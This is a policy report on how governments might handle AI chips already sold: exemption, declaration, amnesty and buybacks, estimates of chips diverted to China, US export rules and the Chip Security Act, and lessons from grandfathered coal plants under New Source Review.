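# Grandfathering, declaration and amnesty programs for existing AI chip inventories

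## The existing stock of AI chips and the policy options

An AI chip is a data-center processor built to train or run artificial intelligence models. The best known is the American company Nvidia's H100. Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei also design AI chips. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of the more powerful chips to China. Legislators and researchers have proposed ways to track them, including registers of owners, inspections, and chips whose approximate location can be verified.

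Schemes to track AI chips are easiest to apply to chips that nobody has bought yet, but millions are already running, and governments have to decide what to do about them. A government can exempt these chips, make their owners declare them, offer amnesty to people who hold them unlawfully, reward registration, add new features to them, or buy them back. Governments have had the same problem with firearms, power plants, refrigerants, ivory and hidden bank accounts, and most of the evidence on what works comes from those cases.

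### From the factory to the user

Nearly all designers of AI chips have them made by TSMC of Taiwan. Google and Amazon have so far kept most of their own chips for their own data centers, so the supply chain for those chips is short after manufacture. Nvidia sells to outside customers. Much of its hardware goes first to a server maker such as Supermicro or Dell, which installs the chips in servers, and then, sometimes through a distributor, to the company that will run them. If that company is a cloud provider, the people who use the chips never own them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a database from a research institute that tracks trends in AI, attributes such chips to the cloud company; OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware behind their models. Any owner can later resell a server, directly or through a reseller.

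Each step in the supply chain makes the designer's sales records less useful for locating a chip. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which can be the server maker, according to Epoch AI.

A chip has a serial number, which appears on labels and in the manufacturer's records. Modern chips also hold a cryptographic key, which they can use to prove their identity by signing a reply to a challenge, a process called attestation. The key also makes it possible to verify a chip's location. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server.

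The labels that identify servers can be removed. US prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of helping to send servers to China, and GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* describes how the smugglers allegedly removed labels and serial numbers with a hairdryer and showed inspectors dummy servers. A cryptographic key inside a chip is much harder to move. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, reads Nvidia's documentation as showing that its processors already contain the necessary key. But someone must be able to query the chip, and an owner with something to hide can keep it offline.

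A chip registry would link these identifiers to owners. It would record each chip's owner and location, and the parties to a sale would have to update the entry, much as they do when a car is sold. Researchers working on export enforcement began to propose a registry in 2023. Late that year, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, thought smuggling was still small but expected larger operations to follow, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Meanwhile, private companies have done much of the checking. Nvidia requires buyers of its high-end servers to certify how and where they use them and to accept inspections. GZERO Media reports that the checking often falls to local salespeople at Nvidia and Supermicro, who have an interest in making more sales.

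### How many chips there are, and who owns them

Chip companies do not consistently publish what they sell, so figures for the world's stock are estimates. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) puts shipments by the five largest designers at roughly 20 million chips by the end of 2025. Nvidia accounted for about half of the units and over 66 percent of the computing power.

Because a new chip can do several times the work of an old one, analysts often count in H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiply by the number of chips. The stock at the end of 2025 also comes to somewhere near 20 million H100-equivalents, which is close to the number of chips only because the mix happens to average about one H100-equivalent per chip.

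Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates how many chips Nvidia has sold by dividing its reported revenue among chip types, then converting each share into units using prices gathered from analysts and the press. In most of its 90 percent intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound. The database counts delivered chips, including those not yet installed, and does not subtract chips that have since gone out of service. Including these retired chips probably distorts the total only slightly while the stock is growing so fast.

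Ownership of AI chips is concentrated and becoming more so. Epoch AI estimates that the "hyperscalers" (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google alone held about a quarter, and Chinese companies together held just over 5 percent, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page draws on customs records, which indicate where chips are rather than who owns them. It reports that 72 percent of the computing power since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself.

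The ownership figures rest on a mix of company statements, analysts' estimates and capital spending. The evidence can be thin even for CoreWeave, which discloses more than most and is the largest neocloud, a company whose main business is renting out AI chips. It reported 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024. In 2025 it published only the megawatts, so Epoch AI used the power that each type of chip draws to estimate that CoreWeave had about 497,000 GPUs in operation by the end of the year. Other owners' chips are unlikely to be easier to count.

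### Documented, lost from view, diverted

For policy purposes, existing AI chips fall into three groups: chips that are lawfully held and documented, chips that were lawfully sold but are no longer tracked after resale, and diverted chips.

The documented group is by far the largest. It includes the hyperscalers, CoreWeave, the AI developer xAI (now part of SpaceX) and the Chinese companies that bought chips through legal channels. "Documented" means that the owner could produce invoices and an inventory if asked, not that any authority has them.

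Chips lost from view were sold lawfully and then changed hands so many times that no one earlier in the supply chain knows who has them. Their present holders may have done nothing wrong. Nobody seems to have measured this group, but a rough upper limit is the computing power for which Epoch AI knows of no comprehensive breakdown of owners. That is about a quarter of Nvidia's total, or around a sixth of the world's. It includes dozens of smaller neoclouds and many of the data centers that governments outside the United States have championed. Most of these owners presumably know what they have, so the group of chips lost from view must be a good deal smaller.

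Diversion is the movement of a chip to a user or country for which it was not authorized. Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether chips have been diverted or they simply don't know where the chips are. According to Bloomberg reporting quoted by Epoch AI, the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia's own catalog of Megaspeed's sites accounted for the equivalent of about 86,000, which leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for. Those may be in China, but Epoch AI's model allows that none of them are. Megaspeed needed no license for the purchases, because companies in Singapore could buy such chips freely until a Commerce Department rule of November 2026, as Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* explains.

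### How much has been diverted

The most careful public estimate is Epoch AI's. Its researchers added up the chips reported as allegedly diverted or missing in indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, and got nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Some of those allegations may be false, and some of the shipments may never have reached China. To account for shipments that went unnoticed, the researchers assumed that between 10 and 80 percent of diversion appears in the public record, with 25 percent as the middle value. This guess was informed by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. They also estimated the same quantity by multiplying the number of dealers in China's gray market by the volume each one moves.

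The export-side estimate has a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents, and the dealer-side estimate has a median of about 700,000. Combining the two gives a median of 660,000, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The combined median would be about 3 percent of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's.

Two earlier estimates are close to this. CNAS estimated the 2024 flow at 140,000 chips, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated a cumulative total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed parts of the CNAS model of dealers, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if the estimates were independent. Trade statistics are a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in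 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Such gaps can have innocent causes, though this one is large.

SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, has a higher estimate and believes that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* divides that figure by the rated power of a single chip to get between 1.5 and 2.1 million chips, depending on the model. This conversion is the outlet's own guess. If the gigawatts include servers and cooling, which roughly double the power draw, the number of chips halves, and the total falls to between about 1.1 and 1.9 million H100-equivalents. That would overlap with the upper part of Epoch AI's range, and some of the remaining difference could be smuggling after 2025, when Epoch AI's count stops.

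Nvidia disagrees with all of this. Its spokesperson, in Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, cited "less than one half of one percent in recent court cases". Court cases cover only detected diversion, so the figure is closer to a lower bound than an estimate. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, likewise thinks its own tally of diverted chips in public records is almost certainly too low.

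The 3 percent figure is also an average, and the diverted share may be much higher in some parts of the market. Epoch AI assumes that smuggled chips left through server makers and small Asian cloud companies rather than through the largest customers. If so, almost all of them came from the sixth of the world's computing power that has no published breakdown, and the diverted share of that sixth would be about one chip in six.

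### Six ways to deal with chips already sold

Exemption, or grandfathering, frees goods from a new rule if they were made, sold or installed before a cut-off date. It is attractive because owners do not have to do anything. However, the authority learns nothing about the old chips, and from then on it must be able to tell them from new ones.

Declaration requires owners to report which chips they hold and where. The reports cover holdings on a single date. Declaration becomes registration if the authority identifies each chip and its owner and keeps the entries up to date.

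An amnesty gives people a limited period to report or surrender unlawful holdings with reduced penalties or none. It is meant for holders who won't file an ordinary declaration because it would incriminate them. Voluntary self-disclosure offers similar leniency but has no closing date.

Registration benefits give owners who enter their chips in the register something that other owners do not get, such as maintenance, software updates or quicker export licenses. The benefit has to be worth more to the owner than staying unlisted, and hard to get elsewhere.

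Retrofit means adding a required feature to equipment already in use. For AI chips, this would usually be a software or firmware update. An update might, for instance, switch on the location verification that the Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in 2025, would require. If the hardware lacks the necessary parts, a retrofit requires physical work on the machine or is impossible.

In a buyback, the authority pays owners to surrender a good and then destroys, removes or replaces it. Buying back AI chips would be expensive. Tom's Hardware reports that servers with Nvidia's A100, a five-year-old chip, have tripled in price and cost up to $82,000.

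### What the program is for

Whether any of these options succeeds depends on the government's goal, which may be to know where chips are, to stop diversion, or to be able to impose limits later, such as on very large training runs.

If a general picture is enough, five companies could supply most of it, since their declarations would cover 71 percent of the world's computing power. The same five declarations would do almost nothing about diversion, because the chips that disappear belong to other firms. Later limits ask for the most, since a small missing share can matter a great deal. The 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI thinks were smuggled are comparable to everything that xAI had at the end of 2025. A register could therefore be 97 percent complete and still miss hardware on the scale of a leading laboratory's. (In practice the smuggled chips are spread over many buyers, which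 makes them harder to use together.)

### Chips beside guns, power plants and cars

The older programs are useful evidence only to the extent that AI chips resemble the goods those programs covered, and the resemblance is closer in some respects than in others.

Large AI chip holdings resemble power plants in having few owners, all of them known, while the bottom of the market is more like that for guns or used cars, which have millions of owners. According to Epoch AI, Wall Street Journal reporters found more than 70 distributors of restricted chips on Chinese online marketplaces, many of them selling a few dozen chips at a time.

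Guns can work for generations and power plants for decades, but Epoch AI found that the median time from a leading AI chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years. The price of old A100 servers suggests that chips stay useful for much longer than that. Epoch AI also estimates that the computing power sold each quarter grows about 2.5 times a year. If that continues, the chips in use today will provide about 40 percent of total computing power in one year, 16 percent in two and 6 percent in three, even if none are scrapped. An exemption for old chips would therefore become less important on its own, much faster than one for old power plants, although the exempt chips would still exist and be just as capable.

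AI chips are harder to hide than handguns but easier to hide than power plants. A high-end server is about the size of a refrigerator and can weigh several thousand pounds. Nvidia's Jensen Huang used to insist that such machines were too big to smuggle, but Taiwanese prosecutors have since charged several people with getting 74 of them into China, in an operation that reportedly used forklifts and shipping containers, according to GZERO Media. Once installed, a server can't be distinguished from others from outside the building. The Israeli security firm Lava identified 32 restricted chips inside China Telecom's network through their monitoring software, but could not tell which building they were in. Large clusters are more conspicuous because each chip draws about a kilowatt, so 100,000 of them need about 100 megawatts, not counting cooling.

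The last difference is that AI chips depend more on their maker. A gun needs only ammunition, and an independent garage can keep most cars running, but an AI chip relies on its designer for drivers, firmware and often spare parts. This gives Nvidia leverage over its customers that no gunmaker has. That leverage may be limited in practice, because smuggled chips do run in China and their owners can refuse any update that would report the chips' location.

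## Legal triggers that bring older chips under a rule

Whether a tracking rule covers an existing chip depends on the rule's trigger, which can be the chip's date of sale, a transfer to someone else, a particular use, or mere possession. Since 2025, American officials and legislators have written rules and bills based on the first three triggers but have mostly avoided possession.

### What each trigger covers

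A rule based on the date of sale applies only to chips sold after a cut-off. If the cut-off is the day the rule takes effect, the whole existing stock is exempt, including diverted chips. The authority must also be able to show when a chip was sold, which gets harder with every resale.

A transfer trigger covers an old chip once its owner sells it or ships it to another country. This works best in the resale market, where regulators tend to lose track of chips, because each sale is a chance to record the new owner. It does little about the largest holdings, since Google or Microsoft can run a chip in one data center until they retire it. It also gives owners a reason to keep their chips or to sell them without reporting the sale.

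Under a use trigger, the rule applies when someone uses a chip for a listed purpose, such as supplying computing power to a Chinese company, even if the chip has not moved. Idle chips and chips used for permitted work stay outside the rule. Outsiders can rarely see what a chip is doing, so the authority depends on what the operator knows about its customers and is willing to report.

Possession is the only trigger that would cover all the documented chips at once. It would formally cover diverted chips too, although their holders have the most to lose by coming forward. It is also the hardest trigger to defend legally, because the owner has done nothing except keep what it bought. If the rule made the chips unusable, owners might claim compensation for taken property. A government can usually impose such a duty only within its own territory or on its own companies, which is a serious limit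 when the chips are abroad.

### The AI Diffusion Rule counted from January 2025

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule shows how much a cut-off date can leave out. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, published the rule in January 2025 as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. It would have required licenses for AI chips worldwide and given countries allocations of computing power, and BIS would have counted incoming chips against those allocations.

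The unit was total processing performance (TPP), a chip's peak rate in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832.

According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), exports and re-exports counted against each country's allocation from 1 January 2025. BIS called these ceilings "installed base allocations", but they did not count earlier imports, so a country that had imported 50,000 H100s in 2024 would still have had its full allocation. At the growth rate Epoch AI estimates, chips sold before 2025 still provided roughly 40 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

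The same rule treated companies differently. Some could apply for a data center authorization, which exempted their chips from the host country's allocation. Companies with the broadest authorization could place at most 25 percent of their total computing power outside a group of favored countries. The text of the regulation on CustomsMobile defines that total as all the advanced chips that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries own, so older chips counted and made the allowance larger. A company with 400,000 H100s could have kept 100,000 of them outside the favored countries, regardless of when it bought them. One likely reason for the difference is that a company can count its own chips, while nobody had a reliable count of the chips in a country.

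None of this was tried. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally rescinded most of it in November 2026.

### The Chip Security Act depends on movement

The Chip Security Act would require some form of anti-diversion check on AI chips abroad. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) proposed in June 2026 to add the Act to the House's annual defense bill. This version would give the Commerce Secretary a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on any covered product that someone exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow a reliable check on whether the chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern", which includes any country under a US arms embargo.

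Non-electronic mechanisms would qualify, including periodic on-site audits or inventories and attestations by an American company that keeps secure control of the chips. Location verification is another option, but the text does not direct the Secretary to require any location check that involves physically changing the hardware. Older servers should therefore be able to comply when they change hands.

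This duty does not apply to a chip that is never moved again. If a Malaysian company bought H100s in 2024 and runs them in the same building until they fail, nobody has to add anything to them or audit them.

The Secretary could still try to find out about those chips. The bill says the Secretary "may" verify the ownership and location of a product that "has been exported", and may keep a record of each product's location and current end user. That wording covers chips that left the United States years ago. However, the power to demand information for that record applies to people involved in the design, sale, oversight or distribution of a product "being exported", and the present tense could exclude an owner whose only purchase was in 2024.

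Nvidia regularly exports chips, so the Secretary could ask it for information and might argue that this includes old sales records. But those records often trace chips only as far as the server maker. Unless existing export control law lets the Secretary require owners to report their old chips abroad, the Secretary could keep a register of those chips but would have no clear power to make owners report them.

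The bill does not cover chips in the United States until someone exports them. By Epoch AI's count, this leaves out 72 percent of the world's AI computing power. Another 10 percent is in China, where owners are unlikely to cooperate, so in practice the bill applies to the remaining 18 percent or so.

The timetable would make the exempt stock larger. The Secretary has 210 days to report to Congress on possible mechanisms, 270 days to propose regulations and a year to finish them. Chips exported in the meantime would not need a mechanism until they next moved. If the world's computing power keeps growing by a factor of 2.5 each year, chips sold during that year would provide about 60 percent of the total by the end of it. Foreign buyers who did not want to be tracked would have a reason to order early.

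In early December 2026, the act was close to becoming law. Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg reported on 4 December that House and Senate leaders and the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had agreed to attach it to the final defense package. Her unnamed sources said the bills had undergone "minimal changes" and the package could be released within days. Congress still had to pass the package, but it has passed a defense bill every year for half a century. Even minimal changes could matter for existing chips. For instance, if the final text replaced "being exported" with "that has been exported", the Secretary could demand information from people who bought their chips long ago.

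### The remote access rule depends on use

A Chinese company can use an AI chip that stays in Malaysia. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that US rules kept Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips but seemed to let them rent the chips in other countries. In November 2026, BIS (2026) released a rule to stop such rentals. The rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council and took effect on 19 November.

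Its central provision, section 744.24 of the export regulations, requires a license to export, re-export or transfer AI chips when the supplier has "knowledge" that they are going to a data center that supplies, or will supply, restricted customers with more than 12 million TPP in total. Restricted customers are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China. "Knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability that the chips are going to such a data center.

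At a TPP of 15,832 each, 758 H100s (95 servers with eight chips each) exceed the threshold of 12 million, as do 223 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips. The threshold applies to the total computing power available to restricted customers across data centers that share workloads, so an operator with 10,000 H100s could rent 700 of them to Chinese firms and remain below it.

The rule covers chips that are already installed because BIS treats a change of use as a transfer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that an operator makes a "transfer (in-country)" when it switches its chips from a permitted use to a prohibited one, even if the chips stay where they are. So a foreign data center that bought its servers in 2024 for local customers needs a license before it rents more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies. According to Morrison Foerster's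 *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), this holds even if the current owner had no part in the original export. The rule therefore applies to chips whose location is no longer known and whose owners may be third or fourth buyers.

Those owners may never be told that a later change of use could require a license. Suppliers have to give recipients this warning, but National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes the duty as covering transactions on or after the effective date, so no one has to warn a company that bought its servers two years earlier.

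Operators that were already serving restricted customers when the rule came out have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to obtain a license if they want to continue. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", as Morrison Foerster quotes the rule. That threat is serious for a cloud company that needs more chips to expand, but less so for an operator that already has all the hardware it wants.

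The rule also let qualifying shipments that were already on their way on 19 November continue under the old rules if they arrived within 30 days.

A separate license requirement depends on the country, regardless of how the chips are used. Suppliers now need a license to send AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with a different exception. In the first five countries, suppliers do not need a license if the recipient's headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States and the supplier sends BIS monthly reports with detailed product information. These reports should give BIS a good picture of new deliveries to American cloud companies, but a server that such a company installed in Malaysia in 2024 would presumably not appear unless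 it changed hands.

However, American ownership does not exempt a foreign data center from section 744.24. The rule's text does not cover data centers inside the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent chips there without the operator needing a license under this provision.

### Whether Commerce can reach back, and abroad

Requiring a license for a future change of use is only mildly retroactive, because an owner who bought chips under different rules can comply by leaving their use unchanged. BIS has also made a bolder claim about past exports. An October 2023 rule prohibited exports of advanced chips to third countries when they were "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now says this prohibition has always applied when such a company is the exclusive or primary remote user, meaning it uses more than half of a data center's computing power.

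On this reading, a supplier that shipped servers to Malaysia in 2024, knowing that a Chinese company would rent most of the capacity, broke the law at the time. Chips that their owners considered lawful and documented would count as diverted from the start. BIS says that such companies should make a voluntary self-disclosure.

Morrison Foerster call BIS's statements about earlier deployments "contestable", and the best argument against those statements is BIS's own record. WilmerHale quote earlier guidance in which BIS said that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its powers to cloud computing. Congress has not passed it. It is hard to see why BIS wanted the bill if it already had the authority.

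BIS can reply that it is still regulating hardware. In the rule, it calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", as reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). US export law already covers re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, and section 744.24, at least in form, sets a condition on moving and using chips.

This argument is strongest when someone ships new chips to a data center that serves Chinese customers, and weaker when the chips are already installed and only the customer changes. The 90-day provision looks weakest of all, since an operator that continues to serve the same Chinese customers has not moved any chips or changed their use. WilmerHale points out that the rule does not specify which prohibition the operator's license would lift. Congress could settle part of the dispute through the AI Overwatch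 Act, which is in the same defense package as the Chip Security Act and has its own provisions on remote access.

Even a clear legal power would be difficult to use abroad. US export law still applies to a chip after it is exported, and under the foreign direct product rule it can also apply to chips made outside the United States with American technology. A Malaysian company can therefore violate US law without ever dealing with an American company, but American officials cannot search its building without Malaysia's cooperation.

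The US government has leverage over future supply. If a data center declines to provide enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, and the supplier has to resolve the doubt before selling the chips. Commerce has also said it could impose import restrictions, among other measures, on countries that tolerate evasion. Host governments hold the direct powers. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use.

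### One server in Malaysia

Suppose a Malaysian data center company bought a server with eight H100s in 2024, with no plan to serve Chinese customers. The server has a TPP of 126,656, about 1 percent of the threshold in the remote access rule. The table shows how each measure would treat the server, assuming the Chip Security Act passes in its June 2026 form and its regulations are in force.

| What happens to the server | AI Diffusion Rule's country allocation | Chip Security Act | Remote access rule |
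|---|---|---|---|
| It stays put, with the same use | Not counted | No mechanism required; the Secretary may verify and record it | No license |
| Its owner resells it in Malaysia | Not counted | Mechanism required | License required, unless the buyer is US-headquartered and the seller reports |
| Its owner rents it to a Chinese firm | Not counted | Probably no mechanism required | License required only above 12 million TPP in total |

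In the simplest case, a local resale, the seller needs a license under the remote access rule. Under the Chip Security Act, the server would also need a security mechanism, which could be an audit arrangement or a software update. A seller who complies gives the authorities the new owner's name. A seller who quietly sells the server for cash violates both, but Commerce has no record of the server to check the sale against.

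If the owner rents the server to a Chinese firm, whether a license is needed depends on what else the owner is renting out. Ninety-four such servers provide 11.9 million TPP and need no license. The ninety-fifth takes the total just above 12 million, which triggers the license requirement. The Chip Security Act would add little here. Commerce might argue that the rental counts as a transfer, because the bill takes its definition of that word from existing export control law, but a location check would then only confirm that the server is in Malaysia, which nobody disputes. The bill asks for an initial study of how to detect chips that have been "illegally diverted or accessed", but the mechanisms it then requires only have to detect diversion.

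The server that does not move is the most likely to remain unrecorded. Nvidia might be able to track it through a contract. Eastland reports that neoclouds outside the United States will have to run the company's Fleet Intelligence software, which can show where their processors are when the US government conducts an audit. If this requirement also applies to servers those customers already own, it could cover stationary chips that the bill's mechanism requirement leaves out. Otherwise, recording this server would be compulsory only under a rule triggered by possession. Malaysia's government is best placed to enforce such a rule, since both the server and its owner are in Malaysia.

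## Exemption by date and the record of power plants

The Chip Security Act's main requirement would not apply to a server that nobody moves, as a side effect of how the requirement is triggered. Lawmakers can also exempt existing equipment on purpose, as Congress did for coal-fired power plants in the 1970s. Economists have been studying the plant owners' response ever since.

### Why lawmakers exempt old equipment

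The usual argument for exemption is that people relied on earlier law. Hsu (2006), in *What's Old Is New*, recounts the claim that democratic governments do not change the rules in the middle of the game. A company that lawfully bought 10,000 H100s in 2024 could make the same argument. Its complaint would be reasonable if a new rule made the chips unusable, but much weaker if the rule only required a list of serial numbers.

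Another argument for exempting existing plants is cost. Coal plants can remove sulfur dioxide from their exhaust with equipment called a scrubber, which is cheaper to design into a new plant than to add to an old one. *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) cites Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimates that put the capital cost of a scrubber for a 100-megawatt boiler at $25 million to $150 million. For AI chips, the strength of this argument depends on what the rule requires. Adding new hardware to an old server might be prohibitively expensive, but declaring an old chip should cost about as much as declaring a new one.

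Exemption also makes a rule easier to pass. The legal scholar Richard Revesz, quoted by Harvey (2016), described it as a way to win the support of existing polluters "or at least to blunt the opposition". Stavins (2005) points out in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* that existing firms may even profit from a strict standard for new plants, because it raises their future competitors' costs. Exemption would be worth less to the largest owners of AI chips, because they are also the largest buyers of new ones. Google would still have to comply for the chips it buys each year, and these would soon outnumber its exempt chips.

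The main argument against exemption is that it makes old equipment more valuable. In Stavins's model, a firm runs a machine until its maintenance costs rise to match its revenue. A rule that applies only to new machines makes replacements more expensive, so the firm keeps the old machine longer. It may also run the old machine for more hours, since a new one with pollution controls costs more to operate. Together, these responses are called the old-plant effect. If old machines are much dirtier than new ones, stricter standards for new machines can temporarily increase total pollution.

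### New Source Review

The Clean Air Act of 1970 had the EPA set emission limits for new power plants and left most regulation of existing plants to the states. A large coal boiler begun after 1971 could emit at most 1.2 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million British thermal units of heat, a limit its owner could meet by burning low-sulfur coal. In 1977 Congress added New Source Review, a permit program for new and modified plants, along with stricter sulfur limits that effectively required scrubbers. Between 2002 and 2014, a permit for a new coal boiler took 496 days on average, according to Bialek and colleagues.

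Legislators in 1977 expected the exempt plants to close on their own because they thought a boiler lasted about 30 years. Senator Howard Baker predicted that most of the 200 coal plants over 20 years old would close within 5 to 20 years. But Congress set no deadline, and more than 40 percent of the coal boilers active in 1977 were still running in 2018.

An old plant was supposed to lose its exemption if its owner modified it. The Act defines a modification as a physical change, or a change in how a plant operates, that increases emissions. Taken literally, that could include replacing a worn-out pipe, so the EPA excluded routine maintenance, repair and replacement, but it gave owners little guidance on what counted as routine. *New Source Review*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, criticizes the agency for preferring to settle such questions through informal negotiation with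 each owner. The Center for Progressive Reform, which usually wants stricter regulation, partly blames the agency's broad reading of the exclusion for the old plants' long lives.

Bushnell and Wolfram (2006), in *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, describe how the dispute developed. In 1988 the EPA decided that a Wisconsin utility's plan to overhaul several coal units was not routine, and a federal court agreed in 1990. In 1992 the agency softened its position on projects that raised emissions only because they made a plant more efficient. In November 1999 the Justice Department sued seven utilities, alleging that they had rebuilt old plants without permits, in some cases 15 to 20 years earlier. It sought new pollution controls or closure, plus penalties of up to $27,500 a day. The utilities said the EPA had radically redefined routine maintenance, but the EPA denied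 changing its interpretation.

The modification trigger could discourage improvements as well as life extensions. In 2000, Detroit Edison wanted to replace failing turbine blades with a more fuel-efficient design. An EPA regional administrator ruled that this was a major modification, and the company eventually agreed to hold the plant's output at its earlier level.

In 2003 the EPA issued a rule that counted replacement work as routine if it cost no more in a year than 20 percent of the plant's capital cost. Bushnell and Wolfram thought this threshold was high enough to remove nearly all the risk to existing plants. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in 2006 because the Clean Air Act covers "any" physical change that increases emissions.

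In *Environmental Defense v. Duke Energy* (2007), the Supreme Court considered the other half of the definition, what counts as an increase in emissions. By the late 1980s, some of Duke's exempt plants were often or always out of service. Bialek and colleagues cite court documents showing that between 1988 and 2000 the company replaced or redesigned boiler parts in such plants, at several times the original cost of the generating unit. The refurbished boilers could run for more hours a year, but Duke argued that only an increase in the hourly rate of emissions mattered. The Court held that the EPA could look at annual emissions instead, but did not decide whether the work was routine.

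The exemption is still in place. In September 2025 the EPA eased a different part of the program by letting developers who don't yet have a permit start work on the parts of a site that emit nothing, and it planned to write the change into its regulations in 2026. The change helps developers build new plants sooner but requires nothing of old ones.

### How large the old-plant effect was

Most of the studies find that owners kept exempt plants longer. The studies differ on the size of the effect and on whether it increased pollution.

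Maloney and Brady (1988), in *Capital Turnover and Marketable Pollution Rights*, compared investment in new power plants across places and over time. According to Stavins, they found less investment where air regulation was stricter and concluded that the delay in retiring old plants had harmed the environment. Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue (1993) studied 44 private utilities from 1969 to 1983. They estimated that regulation made the average plant 3.29 years older, an increase of 24.6 percent, but found no significant effect of that extra age on emissions. They also estimated that emissions would have been 34.6 percent higher without regulation.

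Stavins suggests that no effect on emissions appeared because old coal plants may not have been much dirtier than new ones, whose fuel efficiency stopped improving in the 1970s. Both studies also measured the strictness of regulation by how much state air agencies spent, which reflects the federal exemption only indirectly. States with older plants may have spent more on regulating them.

In *Plant Vintages, Grandfathering, and Environmental Policy*, an early version of an article published in 2011, Heutel (2010) modeled how each boiler's owner decides every year whether to replace it, add a scrubber or switch to cleaner coal. He fitted the model to data on about 1,800 boilers a year from 1985 to 1995. In 1985, 87 percent of them were exempt from the performance standards that came out of the 1970 Act. When he removed this exemption in a simulation, owners scrapped about 350 more boilers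 in the first year, and by 1995 sulfur dioxide emissions were 60 percent lower than with the exemption.

That result depends on how owners can comply. The actual standards limited emissions per unit of fuel. When Heutel instead modeled them as a charge on total emissions, owners could comply by running their old boilers less, and emissions fell by only 5 percent. He also found that stricter standards for new boilers slowed replacement without raising emissions, because the new boilers that owners no longer installed would mostly have burned coal.

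Bushnell and Wolfram's evidence on retirements is mixed. In their 2006 draft, power plants in counties that failed the federal ozone standard were about three times as likely to retire as comparable plants elsewhere, even though replacements in those counties faced stricter rules. The difference was smaller when much of the rest of the state had also failed the standard, which made it hard for owners to build replacements nearby. This smaller difference suggests an old-plant effect, but local pressure to clean up the air was evidently stronger in many places.

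Bushnell and Wolfram also studied what happened when the EPA began enforcing the modification rule aggressively. Plants that already had scrubbers faced little risk from enforcement, so the two researchers compared them with plants that had none. In one estimate, based on data from 329 plants, capital spending at the plants without scrubbers fell by 6.1 percent relative to the others between 1998 and 2002, though several other versions of the analysis showed no clear effect. Fuel efficiency did not get measurably worse. The published article, *Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram 2012), also reports lower investment and no discernible effect on emissions. So the utilities were probably right that the rule discouraged investment, but their warnings about wasted fuel look exaggerated.

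*Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the 2022 working paper, provides the best evidence on how long owners kept exempt boilers. It compares exempt boilers with those subject to New Source Review, using a new dataset to account for differences in state sulfur rules. Exemption lowered a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60 percent, which implies a drop from about 4 percent to 1.6 percent. If those rates stayed constant, half of a group of boilers would be retired after 17 years without the exemption and after 43 years with it.

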